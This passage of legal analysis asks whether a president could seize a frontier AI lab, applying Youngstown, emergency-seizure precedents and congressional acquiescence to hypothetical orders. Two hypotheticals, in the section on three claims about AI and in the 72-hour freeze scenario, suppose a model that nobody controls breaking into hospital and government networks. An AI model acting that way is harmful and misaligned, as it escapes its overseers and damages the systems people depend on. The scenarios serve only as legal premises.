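Congress has considered licensing frontier AI since at least May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw the licenses. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework that September. In December 2024 a bipartisan group led by Senator Mitt Romney introduced a bill to create a Commerce Department office to review frontier models for extreme risks. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

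The proposal closest to Order A is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 but Congress has not passed. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department and fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying advanced systems without complying. The program would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, including "potential nationalization."

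A lab could argue from this record that if Congress has not agreed to license frontier models, it can hardly have agreed to let the president take over the companies that make them. It could also argue that the sponsors of the 2025 bill did not think the president could already order nationalization, because they treated it as something for officials to study.

Neither argument carries much weight. The 2025 bill shows what two senators thought, and it would neither authorize nor forbid a seizure if it passed. Bills also fail because a session ends, members disagree about details, or some members think existing law is enough. The Supreme Court warned in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that guessing why Congress declined to pass a bill is a particularly dangerous way to interpret an earlier statute.

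The steel case shows why a failed proposal may not mean that Congress refused the power. In 1941 Senator Tom Connally proposed an amendment to let the president seize plants where a stoppage would unduly impede defense, and Congress did not adopt it that session. Under Frankfurter's method, that might count as a refusal, but Vinson pointed out that opponents had called the amendment unnecessary because they thought the president already had the power.

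Failed bills are stronger evidence of refusal when Congress has also passed laws consistent with that refusal. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Court gave some weight to rejected proposals to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, but it read them alongside six tobacco laws that Congress had enacted since 1965. Taft-Hartley played a similar role in 1952. Congress has passed no comparable statute on who may control a frontier AI lab. The defense act of December 2025 required the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI, which shows that Congress knew the subject was important to the military, but the act does not address taking possession of a company. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but that vote was about the power of the states.

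### The government's case

The government would reply that Congress has never voted on whether a president may seize an AI lab. The 1947 amendment was about plants threatened by strikes. Congress rejected it mainly to protect collective bargaining, and Order A has nothing to do with wages or unions. Taft worried that employers or workers would hold out for a government takeover, but nobody expects Anthropic's engineers to do that.

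Frankfurter's reasoning partly helps the government, because he distinguished between a problem that Congress had specifically addressed and a situation it had never considered. In 1952, he found it impossible to infer a grant of seizure power because Congress had consciously withheld it, but Congress could not have consciously withheld power over model weights before it had heard of them.

*Dames & Moore* also helps the government. The Court reasoned that Congress cannot anticipate every action a president may need to take, and that its failure to delegate a specific power does not necessarily imply disapproval, especially in foreign policy and national security. The government would argue that the conditions in a few old supply laws do not settle who should control a new kind of technology.

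This position would be awkward for an administration that might later want Order B. To defend Order A, officials would have to argue that a 1948 law about articles and materials doesn't cover frontier models, but to send a lab a section 18 order, they would have to argue that it does. The lab would have the opposite problem, since it would want a broad reading of section 18 against Order A and a narrow one against Order B.

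The lab can hold both positions by relying on *Little v. Barreme*, in which Marshall read a narrow grant of power as excluding other captures. It could argue that section 18 lets the president take facilities only after an order for goods goes unfilled, and that because the grant is narrow, he may not take the rest of a company's property. The government's two positions are harder to reconcile, although it could present them as alternatives in different cases.

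### How broadly should a court describe the subject?

Most of this disagreement is about how generally to describe the subject of Order A. The order falls in Jackson's third category if the subject is the seizure of private businesses, and in the second if it is control of frontier AI models. Both descriptions are accurate, and Jackson's framework has no rule for choosing between them.

The 1952 opinions give some guidance, and Jackson's described the issue most broadly. He wrote that Congress had not left "seizure of private property an open field," and he treated the needs of the government and the protection of the general economy as separate purposes with separate procedures. Two of the three procedures he listed had nothing to do with strikes. He did not ask whether Congress had discussed steel in particular. That narrower approach would have let Truman argue that no statute dealt with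 a nationwide steel shutdown during the Korean War.

Burton and Clark described the subject more narrowly, as the type of emergency the president faced. Frankfurter was somewhere in between, because the 16 statutes he listed concerned many kinds of facilities, but the refusal he found decisive was about labor disputes. None of the four justices defined the subject by the company's product, as the government would be doing if it insisted on a statute about AI.

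Under Burton and Clark's approach, much would depend on why the president wanted the lab. Order A declares that the models are too important to national security to remain in private hands, which could mean two things.

If the president means that the military needs the models and the owner will not supply them on acceptable terms, he has a supply problem, and Congress has provided a procedure for that in section 18. The procedure may not give officials everything they want from an AI company. But if the president ignores it, he is in much the same position as Truman, and Jackson, Burton and Clark would probably all have ruled against him.

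The president might instead mean that the models are dangerous and that the lab cannot be trusted to control them or protect them from theft. Section 18 was not written for that situation. A judge following Burton or Clark might find that Congress has outlined no procedure for this type of crisis, which would put the order in the second category. Clark would then have asked how grave the situation was, and a peacetime declaration not prompted by an attack or accident would have done little to persuade him. Jackson's description of the field would still cover the order, since the president would be seizing private property by a method Congress had not authorized.

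The broader description seems better supported, at least for an order that takes an entire company. The Supreme Court has adopted Jackson's categories, though not necessarily his account of what counts as the subject in every case. Whatever their company makes, the owners would also lose possession, control of the staff and the right to choose customers. Congress attached conditions to seizure because of those losses. The government's narrower description would be more persuasive for a limited order, such as one that put guards around the weights for a week and left the business alone.

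Lawyers drafting Order A would therefore have good reason to write about danger and omit military needs. They would have trouble separating the two if officials had already complained, as Hegseth did in February 2026, that a supplier would not let the military use its product as it wished.

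## Can the president act as commander in chief or on inherent emergency power?

If Congress has refused a president the power to seize companies, or has said nothing about it, he needs some power of his own. Truman's lawyers looked for one in three clauses of Article II of the Constitution, which creates the presidency. A president who signed Order A or Order C without citing a statute would have to rely on the same clauses.

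### The three clauses of Article II

The vesting clause gives the president "the executive Power." Jackson rejected the claim that this covers every executive power. He thought the clause only gave the president the powers that the rest of Article II describes. He added that the unlimited executive the framers knew best was George III, whose abuses they had listed in the Declaration of Independence.

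The Constitution's text supports a better argument for the president than the one Jackson rejected. Article I gives Congress the legislative powers "herein granted," while Article II's vesting clause has no such limiting words. Alexander Hamilton relied on this difference in 1793 to defend George Washington's proclamation of neutrality in a European war, and supporters of presidential power still cite it. But they mostly use it to claim foreign affairs powers that the Constitution does not assign elsewhere. Control over American businesses is not such a power, because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, military supply and spending.

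In rejecting the commander-in-chief argument, Black allowed that "theater of war" might be an expanding concept, but he would not extend it to a domestic labor dispute. The president's lawyers could use that concession today to argue that the theater of war includes a data center in Texas, since a foreign military can attack one without leaving its own country.

Jackson accepted that only the president commands the armed forces, and he was willing to read that power broadly when the president uses force against the outside world. But only Congress can provide an army to command. Jackson also cited the Third Amendment, under which the army can house soldiers in private homes during a war only as a law prescribes. If the army needs a statute to use private homes in wartime, the president can hardly seize a steel mill without one. Jackson concluded that the military has no prerogative, "without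 support of law, to seize persons or property" because it finds them important or even essential. His conclusion would rebut most of what Hegseth said about Claude in February 2026.

Jackson thought the third clause, on executing the laws, gave the president no power where there was no law. In support, he cited the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking anyone's property without due process of law.

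The president's lawyers would answer by citing *In re Neagle* (1890). The attorney general had assigned a federal marshal to guard a Supreme Court justice, although no statute provided for bodyguards, and the marshal shot a man who attacked the justice. The Court held that the duty to execute the laws includes protecting federal officers. A president might extend that reasoning to federal computers under attack. It would support defending them, but *Neagle* did not involve taking over a private business.

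### Troops abroad and factories at home

Truman's lawyers thought the Korean War was the strongest example for the commander-in-chief argument. Truman had sent troops there on his own constitutional authority and the troops needed steel, so the lawyers argued that he had the power to secure it.

Jackson found no doctrine "more sinister and alarming" than one that would let a president gain power over the economy at home by sending troops abroad. Presidents conduct foreign affairs largely without control, and often without the public knowing what they are doing. Under such a doctrine, a president could increase his domestic power whenever he liked by starting or joining a foreign conflict. Jackson did not need to decide whether the Korean War was lawful, because his objection applied either way.

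The warning applies to the current war with Iran. *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026) recounts that both houses of Congress voted in June 2026, by 215–208 and 50–48, to order American troops out of the war. The resolution did not have the force of law, and American troops were still dying months later. If a president signed Order A during such a war, he could argue that the troops he had sent depended on a lab's models. Truman's Congress, by contrast, kept paying for the Korean War and had not voted to end it. Under the government's theory, a president could send troops on his own authority, keep them there against the votes of both houses, and then cite their needs as a reason to take over a company.

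### Emergencies the justices left open

In the US Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure decision, several justices declined to decide what a president could do in an emergency worse than a strike. Burton set aside invasion and attack, and noted that nobody had defended the seizure as a military command to a nation waging total war or about to face one. Clark thought some emergency authority might be necessary for the Constitution to survive, and he quoted Abraham Lincoln's question about whether it was possible to lose the nation and yet preserve the Constitution. Frankfurter left open whether a president could make a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it.

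Clark and the three dissenters therefore thought the president has some emergency power, while Burton and Frankfurter left the question open. Jackson rejected a general emergency power but treated martial law as a separate, very limited category. Only Black and Douglas clearly ruled out an emergency exception. But Frankfurter, Burton and Jackson also joined Black's opinion, which says the Constitution entrusts lawmaking to Congress alone "in both good and bad times." A judge who wanted to uphold Order C would have to read that sentence in light of the separate opinions. That seems fair, since those justices would not have left open questions they thought they had just answered.

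### The case for wide presidential power

The president's lawyers would probably start with the Civil War. In April 1861, after Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter, Lincoln ordered a blockade of Southern ports while Congress was out of session. The navy captured several ships, and their owners sued. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court upheld the blockade 5–4. The majority reasoned that a president may not start a war, but if someone else starts one he is "bound to resist force by force" without waiting for Congress. It also treated Lincoln's judgment that the rebellion had become a war as conclusive.

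The government kept private property as a result. One captured ship, the Amy Warwick, carried thousands of bags of coffee belonging to merchants in Richmond, Virginia. Their personal loyalty did not matter, because they lived and traded in enemy-held territory.

That last point makes the decision less useful as support for seizing an AI lab. The justices allowed captures that weakened the enemy, and a lab in San Francisco is not in enemy territory. They also noted that statutes of 1795 and 1807 already let the president use the armed forces against invasion and insurrection, and that Congress had approved Lincoln's actions afterward. Teaching American History's *The Prize Cases* adds that all five justices in the majority ruled against the government three years later in *Ex parte Milligan*, which held that military tribunals could not try American citizens where the civilian courts were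 open.

The usual authority for presidential power in foreign affairs is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Under a 1934 congressional resolution, Franklin Roosevelt had banned arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, and prosecutors charged an American manufacturer with breaking the ban. The Court upheld the ban and described the president's power in international relations as "plenary and exclusive," words government lawyers have quoted ever since. Jackson observed in 1952 that the case suggested a president might act abroad without Congress, but not that he might act against a statute.

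The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two weeks later John Yoo, a lawyer in the office, concluded that no statute could limit the president's decisions about terrorist threats or the force to use against them. In October 2001 Yoo and a colleague wrote that the president could also use the military against terrorists inside the United States, and that the Fourth Amendment would not restrict those operations.

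Luban (2008), in *On the Commander in Chief Power*, separates two claims in the Bush administration's position. The constitutional claim was that Article II makes the president alone commander in chief, so the other branches cannot second-guess him. The practical claim was that they should not try, because legislators and judges are poorly placed to make military decisions. The practical claim would carry some weight in a case about AI. Officials might know from intelligence how close a foreign rival was, or what a model had done in classified tests, and a judge would find it hard to evaluate either.

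Support for the constitutional claim has weakened even within the executive branch. In October 2008, under President George W. Bush, the Office of Legal Counsel warned officials not to rely on the memo about military operations at home, and in January 2009 it disavowed several of the broader statements about Congress. Dehn (2011), in *The Commander-in-Chief and the Necessities of War*, noted that Barack Obama's administration had largely abandoned claims of plenary power to fight the nation's wars. A later administration could revive those claims, since its lawyers can overrule their predecessors.

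But Yoo's theory would do little to support Order A even if the courts accepted it. Yoo argued that *Youngstown* did not defeat his conclusions because it concerned a domestic labor dispute, on which Congress makes the laws, and not strategy or tactics in war. On that reading, *Youngstown* still governs domestic industry. Before he joined the government, Yoo had also argued that Congress's main check on a president's war is its power to refuse to fund it. Alexander (2012) examines that theory at length, including its use of the vesting and commander-in-chief clauses and of British practice. A president who could seize supplies that Congress refused to fund would escape the check on which Yoo's own theory depends.

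### Presidents who accepted limits

David Barron, a law professor who had worked in the Office of Legal Counsel, found the new opinions troubling. He said at the Pritzker Military Museum & Library that they had led him to look into the history. He and Martin Lederman, another former lawyer from the office, asked in *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (2008) whether presidents have in fact treated their wartime decisions as beyond Congress's reach. The title refers to Jackson's third category.

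Barron and Lederman found that Congress has regulated the conduct of war and the makeup of the armed forces since Washington's time, and that until recently presidents generally accepted those laws as legitimate. They argue that officials should not lightly abandon two centuries of practice for a claim of unrestricted power, though they do not say that history settles the constitutional question.

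Jackson had advised on one example himself as attorney general. In the summer of 1940, Britain was fighting Germany almost alone, and Roosevelt wanted to send it old destroyers and some small, fast torpedo boats being built for the navy. Jackson advised that one statute permitted the transfer of the destroyers but another prohibited the transfer of the torpedo boats. Roosevelt sent only the destroyers. Even though the vessels were the navy's own and the war was at a desperate point, he did not claim that being commander in chief let him ignore the prohibition.

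A president who claims exclusive power to seize companies has to show that Congress may not legislate on the subject, and Barron and Lederman found Congress legislating on subjects much closer to actual command. A defender of presidential power could reasonably object that a president's compliance with a law doesn't prove he had to comply, since he may have obeyed because he needed Congress's votes. But that would only make the record ambiguous, which is not enough to establish exclusive power.

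### Why recognizing Jerusalem is different

*Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the passport case, shows what a president must prove to win in the third category. The Court considered the constitutional text, its own precedents, historical practice, and whether the country needed a single decision-maker. All four favored the president, though not equally. The country needed a single decision-maker, for example, because other governments would be confused if one branch recognized a foreign government and another rejected it.

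A president defending Order A would do badly on each point. The constitutional text, *Youngstown* and a century of seizure statutes all count against him, and letting Congress decide when the government may take over an American company would cause no diplomatic confusion. *Zivotofsky* gave a president his clearest victory over a statute, but it also weakened *Curtiss-Wright*, the precedent that lawyers defending Order A would most like to cite. The government had relied on *Curtiss-Wright* to seek a much broader ruling that the president has exclusive authority over diplomatic relations. The Court declined and said that *Curtiss-Wright* did not support it.

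### Taking property on the battlefield

Military officers have the power to take private property in an emergency without a statute. This power is much older than Youngstown, and the Court has defined it fairly precisely.

The leading case arose from the war with Mexico. Harmony, a New York merchant, had the government's permission to follow American troops through Chihuahua with wagons of goods. When he decided to turn back, Colonel Alexander Doniphan ordered an officer to make him join an expedition against the city of Chihuahua, about 300 miles away. The army used his wagons and mules in battle, and he later lost his goods to the Mexican authorities. He sued the officer who had carried out the order, and a jury awarded him about $90,800.

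The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award in *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1852). Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that an officer may take private property to keep it from the enemy or to use it for the public, but only if the danger is "immediate and impending" or the need is so urgent that the civil authorities would act too late. A court judges the emergency by what the officer had reasonable grounds to believe at the time, so an honest mistake based on false intelligence does not make him liable. Good motives alone do not protect him. Doniphan's seizure was unlawful because nobody was threatening his camp and he had taken the wagons to help a distant expedition succeed.

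The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Russell*, the steamboat case that Vinson cited in 1952, involved takings that met the test. In its order for one of the three Civil War transports, the Liberty, the army cited "imperative military necessity" and asked for the boat's services "for a brief period," which turned out to be 26 days. The owner's crews kept running the boats, and the army returned each one when it had finished. The Court awarded the owner $41,355. It also required that the emergency leave no time to turn to another source of supply, a condition that would be important for an AI lab.

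Six months after the steel decision, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc* (1952), a case about oil terminals in Manila that American engineers had blown up on 31 December 1941 as Japanese troops entered the city. The government had paid for the fuel and vehicles that the army used or destroyed, but it refused to pay for the terminals. The Court agreed that it owed nothing for them, because the army had destroyed them to keep them from the enemy and had not taken them for its own use. Douglas, joined by Black, dissented on compensation but wrote that he had "no doubt" about the military's authority to destroy the terminals. So even the two justices who took the strictest view of presidential power in the steel case accepted that soldiers can destroy private property without a statute when an enemy is about to capture it.

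### Three claims about AI

How a president describes the danger from a frontier lab would affect how much of this law helps him.

The president might claim control of a model as commander in chief by calling it a weapon, but that would strengthen Congress's claim to decide who owns it, because the Constitution leaves it to Congress to decide how the country acquires its arms. The president does control the weapons the armed forces possess, including the copies of Claude on defense networks. But private companies have made American weapons since the founding, and few would argue that the president may take over a factory because it makes missiles.

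The president might say that a foreign rival is about to overtake the United States, and that only a government-run project can stay ahead. This is the claim that worries people most in discussions of nationalization, and it may someday be true. Legally, though, it resembles Doniphan's reason for taking the wagons, because the government would be taking property to help a long undertaking succeed. A president also has time to ask Congress during a race that has lasted for years. His lawyers would reply that a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive, so a delay of weeks would be too long. A court might believe them and still ask why he had not gone to Congress when the lead first began to shrink.

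The risk of theft gives a president a better argument for seizure than competition does. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. *Mitchell* would help a president who had evidence that enemy agents were copying a lab's weights at that moment, but not one who merely thought the lab careless. In that case, Doniphan had heard rumors that Harmony planned to trade with the enemy, and Taney wrote that "mere suspicions" do not authorize an officer to seize a citizen's property.

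Finally, the president might say that a model is attacking computer systems now, either because someone is misusing it or because nobody controls it. Of these claims, only this one fits the old cases fairly easily. *Russell* refers to "impending public danger" as well as war, so the attacker need not be a foreign state. The Court in *Caltex* also relied on the long-standing rule that officials may destroy a few houses to stop a fire from spreading. It retold the story of a lord mayor of London who, in 1666, refused to pull down forty wooden houses because he feared the owners would sue, after which half the city burned. A president who disconnected the machines running such a model would be in a similar position to a mayor who pulled the houses down. It would be much harder for him to justify also taking over the lab's payroll and customer contracts.

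### Orders A and C

Order A fails under all three clauses because the president faces no attack or immediate danger, and his only reason is the importance of the lab's models, which Jackson would have thought insufficient. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in September that Trump himself considered existing laws, including the Defense Production Act, sufficient to deal with threats from AI, although experts warned that nobody had tested those laws on frontier models.

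Order C is much harder to predict. Suppose a foreign state strikes American bases and disables part of the power grid with malware. Military engineers want a lab's newest model to find and repair the damage, and the president signs Order C the same afternoon.

A court would accept that the country was under attack and that the president could respond with force, but it could still question whether the response required seizing a particular company. In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), the governor of Texas had declared martial law in an oil field and sent troops to limit production. The Supreme Court ruled against him and held that judges may decide whether officials have exceeded the limits of military discretion. A judge would presumably defer more to a president responding to an attack than to a governor responding to a glut of oil.

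The lab would ask why the president had not used the wartime supply statute, 10 U.S.C. 4882, which would have let him send it an order that morning and take its plant if it refused. The president's own power therefore matters mainly in the hours before anyone can deliver an order, and for property the statute may not cover, such as weights and code. The lab would argue that Congress, by granting only this narrow power, denied him any other. The government would answer that Justice Burton left this situation undecided in Youngstown, and that no Congress meant to leave the country undefended because a law written in the style of 1916 mentions only plants. During an actual attack, most judges would probably accept the government's answer for a while.

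How much they accepted would depend on what the president seized. Taking the model and enough computing power to run it would meet the test in *Russell* if no other lab could supply an equivalent quickly. That condition could be hard to meet, because several American companies offer models of similar ability. The lab's consumer business, its revenue and its research on future models have no obvious connection to repairing the grid. Order C covers them anyway, because its wording follows Truman's.

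The order's duration would also matter. After Pearl Harbor, Congress declared war on Japan the next day and passed the First War Powers Act eleven days after the attack. Lincoln called Congress into special session for 4 July 1861, and it approved his actions that summer. These examples suggest that a president can act first in an attack but should expect to need a statute within weeks. For Order C, a court would most likely let the government use the model and the machines for a short period, require it to pay for them, and refuse to let officials run the rest of the company. The period would presumably be longer if the attack had left Congress unable to meet.

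### A 72-hour freeze

Now suppose a lab's model is breaking into hospital and government networks, and the president orders federal officers to keep the lab's computers offline for 72 hours. The order then expires unless Congress extends it. Nobody copies the weights, and the lab's executives stay in charge of everything except the switched-off machines.

This order has better legal support than Order A or the whole of Order C. It responds to an immediate danger, takes no more than the danger requires, and follows the form Frankfurter left open. Clark's approach would also support it if a judge agreed that Congress had set no procedure for an AI model that is attacking other systems. The lab could cite section 706 of the Communications Act, which lets the president close wire facilities only after proclaiming a war or threat of war, but that section was not written for an attack by an American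 company's own product.

The lab's best objection is that a judge could have acted in time. *Mitchell* requires an emergency in which the civil authorities would be too late, and federal magistrates can approve warrants by telephone. In 2021 the FBI used a warrant to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers. But officers who have good reason to expect a warrant may secure a scene while they wait for one. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Supreme Court allowed police to keep a man out of his home for about two hours so that he could not destroy evidence. By that standard, the president could easily justify the first few hours of a freeze. By the second day, he would need a reason for not having gone to a judge, such as evidence that the model would resume its attack and that no existing procedure let a court keep it offline.

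The order would be expensive for the lab. Anthropic took in about $380 million every 72 hours at its second-quarter 2026 rate. It is uncertain whether the government would owe any of that. The government has to pay when it uses someone's property, as it did with the steamboats, but *Caltex* and the cases about fires suggest that it may owe nothing when it acts to stop a danger. The machines may also belong to Amazon or SpaceX, whose other customers would have a stronger claim if officers cut off their service too.

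A president might be tempted to renew the freeze every three days. The first order would expire before most courts could rule on it, although judges can still decide a dispute that is likely to recur and always ends too quickly for a full hearing. But the order was defensible under Frankfurter's opinion because it would end unless Congress approved it, and renewing it without a vote would remove that limit. By the second or third renewal, a judge would probably treat the freeze as an indefinite shutdown and ask what statute allowed it.

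## Can past practice and congressional silence supply the authority?

Even without a statute or an attack to justify a seizure, a president can argue that earlier presidents took over companies, that Congress knew and let them, and that this record shows what the Constitution allows. This method, called historical gloss, uses long, open and accepted government practice to interpret how the Constitution divides power. Acquiescence is Congress's knowing failure to object to such a practice, and courts sometimes treat it as a form of consent. Truman's lawyers lost with this argument in 1952, but the government won with it in 1981 when defending a president who had stopped Americans from suing Iran.

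### Frankfurter's test

The term comes from Frankfurter's concurrence in the US Supreme Court's steel decision. He thought it too narrow to read only the Constitution's words and disregard "the gloss which life has written upon them." A presidential practice could help define the executive power, he wrote, if it was systematic, unbroken, long followed with Congress's knowledge, and never before questioned. He thought tradition could give meaning to the Constitution's text but could not replace the Constitution or a statute. So if a court finds that Congress has already refused the president the power to seize companies, past practice will not authorize Order A.

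Frankfurter's model was *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915). In 1909 President William Howard Taft learned that private parties were acquiring government oil lands so fast that none would be left within months. A statute opened those lands to buyers, but Taft withdrew them from sale while Congress considered a new law. The Court upheld the withdrawal because presidents had made similar ones 252 times in 80 years and Congress had accepted them. John W. Davis signed the government's brief in that case as solicitor general. In 1952 he argued the steel companies' case against Truman, and Vinson's dissent quoted pages of the earlier brief.

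Frankfurter saw an important difference between Taft protecting government-owned land and Truman taking private property. He found no comparable practice of seizing private property when the country was not at war.

### Counting the earlier seizures

Vinson's dissent reviewed presidential initiative from George Washington onward. Many of his examples, such as the Louisiana Purchase, did not involve taking over a business. Frankfurter sorted past seizures by their legal authority.

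| President and period | What he took | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln, 1861 | Rail and telegraph lines leading to Washington | No statute at the time; Congress approved later |
| Wilson, First World War | Eleven industrial facilities | Statutes, or what officials took to be statutory authority |
| Roosevelt, June to December 1941 | An aircraft plant, a shipbuilder and an aircraft-parts plant | No statute that Frankfurter accepted as authority |
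| Roosevelt, before June 1943 | Three other businesses | Existing statutes |
| Roosevelt, December 1941 to June 1943 | Six more seizures, including the coal mines | Congress had declared war |
| Roosevelt, after June 1943 | Montgomery Ward and others | The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 |

He found only three seizures that resembled Truman's, all within six months of 1941. He did not decide whether they were lawful. He thought three isolated cases were too few, too small and too brief to establish a presidential power, and that the legal justifications offered at the time were too weak.

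The best known of the three was Roosevelt's seizure of the North American Aviation plant at Inglewood, California, on 9 June 1941. Jackson, who had defended it as attorney general, explained in 1952 why it did not support Truman's case. The company had binding contracts to supply the government, and a 1940 statute let the president seize plants that refused government orders. Pickets were forcibly keeping workers away from machinery and materials that the government owned. The strike broke the union's own agreement, national labor leaders supported the seizure, and the owners all but consented to it. But in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the owner was the one refusing. A closer parallel to Inglewood would be a lab whose managers wanted federal help because saboteurs had locked them out of their servers.

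Montgomery Ward looks more like an AI company, since neither is an obvious munitions plant. It ran department stores and a mail-order business. After it defied a War Labor Board order about its employees' union, Roosevelt seized its Chicago properties in April 1944 and others around the country that December. The 1943 Act covered facilities equipped to produce "articles or materials," and it was doubtful that a retailer qualified. Attorney General Francis Biddle approved the first seizure in a written opinion. Vinson later took Biddle to mean that the president could act with or without the Act, while Frankfurter thought the opinion rested on the Act.

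A federal appeals court upheld the seizure under the statute, but the Supreme Court later vacated that decision because the dispute had ended. The case therefore adds little support to a claim of power without a statute. It is more useful for Order B because section 18 also uses the words "articles or materials," which the appeals court interpreted broadly.

Vinson would have counted the statutory seizures too, because he thought Congress had only confirmed a power that presidents already had. In 1862, sponsors of a bill on railroad and telegraph seizures said it merely confirmed existing power, and opponents called it unnecessary. In 1943, Senator Millard Tydings proposed to validate Roosevelt's seizure of the coal mines. Sponsors of the pending seizure bill objected that this would cast doubt on the president's power, and the Senate defeated the proposal. Vinson treated both the passage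 of the 1862 bill and the defeat of the 1943 proposal as approval, but a test of acquiescence that every outcome satisfies cannot show what Congress thought.

Some of the history also weakens the case for acting without Congress, because presidents who believed they had a power often asked for a statute anyway. Jackson gave two examples. Shortly before the United States entered the First World War, Wilson told Congress that he no doubt already had authority to arm merchant ships but preferred to act with its approval. In 1941 Roosevelt asked for a law before taking idle foreign ships in American harbors, and Congress passed one.

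Order C has better precedents than Order A. Lincoln took the railroads when fighting had already interrupted the movement of troops to the capital, and Roosevelt made six seizures after Congress had declared war but before it passed the 1943 Act. Frankfurter left those six out of consideration because Truman's lawyers had disclaimed any reliance on a declared war. A president responding to an attack could cite them, although he would have to explain why he had not used the wartime supply statute now in force.

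No president appears to have seized a working company without a statute since 1952, and a 74-year gap makes it hard to call the practice unbroken.

### How *Dames & Moore* inferred consent

The government's strongest precedent on congressional acquiescence is the Supreme Court's *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). In November 1979 Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran and held its staff hostage. Ten days later President Carter declared an emergency and froze the Iranian government's property in the United States under IEEPA. Dames & Moore, an American engineering firm, sued that December, claiming that Iran's Atomic Energy Organization owed it about $3.4 million for studying possible sites for a nuclear power plant. The trial court attached property of Iranian banks so that it could be used to pay the firm if it won.

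On 19 January 1981 the two governments reached a settlement, and Iran released the hostages the next day. The United States promised to cancel the attachments, end Americans' lawsuits against Iran and send the claims to a new international tribunal. Carter ordered the holders of the frozen assets to transfer them. In February President Ronald Reagan suspended the claims that could go to the tribunal. Dames & Moore filed another lawsuit, this time against the American government.

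The Court readily held that Congress had authorized Carter to cancel the attachments, because IEEPA let the president "nullify" interests in foreign property and "compel" its transfer.

The claims were harder, because IEEPA did not authorize the president to suspend a lawsuit. The government also cited the Hostage Act of 1868, which lets a president use necessary means short of war to free Americans whom a foreign government has wrongly imprisoned. The Court was reluctant to rely on it, since Congress had passed it to deal with countries that ignored the citizenship of naturalized Americans. That left Reagan without a specific statute. The Court still upheld the suspension, reasoning as follows:

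1. Congress's failure to grant a particular power does not necessarily mean that it disapproves.
2. IEEPA and the Hostage Act did not cover the suspension, but they showed that Congress wanted presidents to have wide discretion in this area.
3. Presidents had been settling Americans' claims against foreign governments since at least 1799. They had made at least ten binding settlements since 1952, including one with China for $80 million.
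4. Congress had built on that practice. A 1949 law created a commission to distribute the money from a settlement with Yugoslavia and from later ones, and Congress kept amending the law without questioning the president's power to settle.
5. Congress had held hearings on the Iranian agreement but had passed nothing against it, and a Senate committee had called the new tribunal vitally important.

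The Court concluded that Congress could be considered to have consented. It quoted Frankfurter's test and the *Midwest Oil* decision, but warned that past practice "does not, by itself, create power."

This argument relied heavily on the 1949 law. The law is better evidence than silence, because Congress does not usually set up a commission to distribute the proceeds of something it considers illegal. By contrast, the statutes on seizing companies set conditions that a president avoids by acting alone.

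The Supreme Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow. It upheld this settlement because ending the claims was necessary to resolve a major dispute with another country and because Congress had acquiesced. It did not find that presidents have a general power to settle claims. The claimants could still take their claims to the tribunal, and any claims outside its jurisdiction would revive in American courts. An encyclopedia entry on the case, *Dames & Moore v. Regan 453 U.S. 654 (1981)*, describes the ruling as resting on the president's constitutional powers over foreign affairs. On that reading, the ruling gives even less support to a president who wants to run an American business.

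Critics complained that the Court had allowed legislation by acquiescence. Normally a president who wants a new power has to persuade a majority of each house. If silence counts as consent, he can act first, and his opponents need a majority of each house to pass a bill stopping him and two-thirds of each to override his veto. As few as 34 senators can keep the practice going, and a later court may treat Congress's failure to stop it as approval. The objection seems right about silence alone, but in the Iranian case Congress had done more than stay silent.

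### What later courts have accepted

In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), Bush's lawyers cited the claims settlements to defend his order to state courts. The Court replied that the settlements were a particular, long-standing practice that did not include Bush's order. The government could not name an earlier president who had ordered state courts to reopen final criminal judgments. A lab could challenge Order A in the same way by asking which earlier president, in peacetime and without a statute, took over a whole company because its product was important.

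The Supreme Court's most generous recent use of past practice came in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014). The Constitution lets a president fill vacancies without the Senate's approval while the Senate is in recess. In January 2012, Barack Obama used that power to appoint three members of the National Labor Relations Board during a three-day break between brief pro forma sessions. All nine justices held the appointments invalid, but they disagreed about how to read the clause. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for five of them, concluded that it covers breaks within a session as well as between sessions, because presidents had made thousands of appointments during such breaks. He gave that practice weight even though much of it began long after the founding.

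Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the other four, accused the majority of adopting an "adverse-possession theory of executive authority." In property law, adverse possession lets a trespasser who openly occupies land for long enough become its owner. Scalia objected that a president could acquire power the same way.

*Noel Canning* helps the government by showing that a practice need not go back to the 1790s. But Breyer was using practice to interpret the word "recess," which appears in the Constitution. A president defending Order A has no similar clause about seizing companies, so he would be relying on practice to supply the power itself. Obama also lost because the Senate had resisted him by continuing to hold the short sessions, and the Court accepted that the Senate was in session when it said it was.

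The government cited *Dames & Moore* again to defend Trump's emergency tariffs, which the Supreme Court rejected in February 2026. Six justices called the case "exceedingly narrow" and pointed to the warnings in the 1981 opinion itself. They also treated the fact that no earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs as strong evidence that the power did not exist. The government had cited a 1977 House report to show that Congress knew how a court had read an older trade law. But the report described how presidents had turned that law "through usage" into something quite different from what Congress had intended. The Court said this was hardly a stamp of approval, so evidence that Congress knew about a practice does not by itself show that Congress accepted it.

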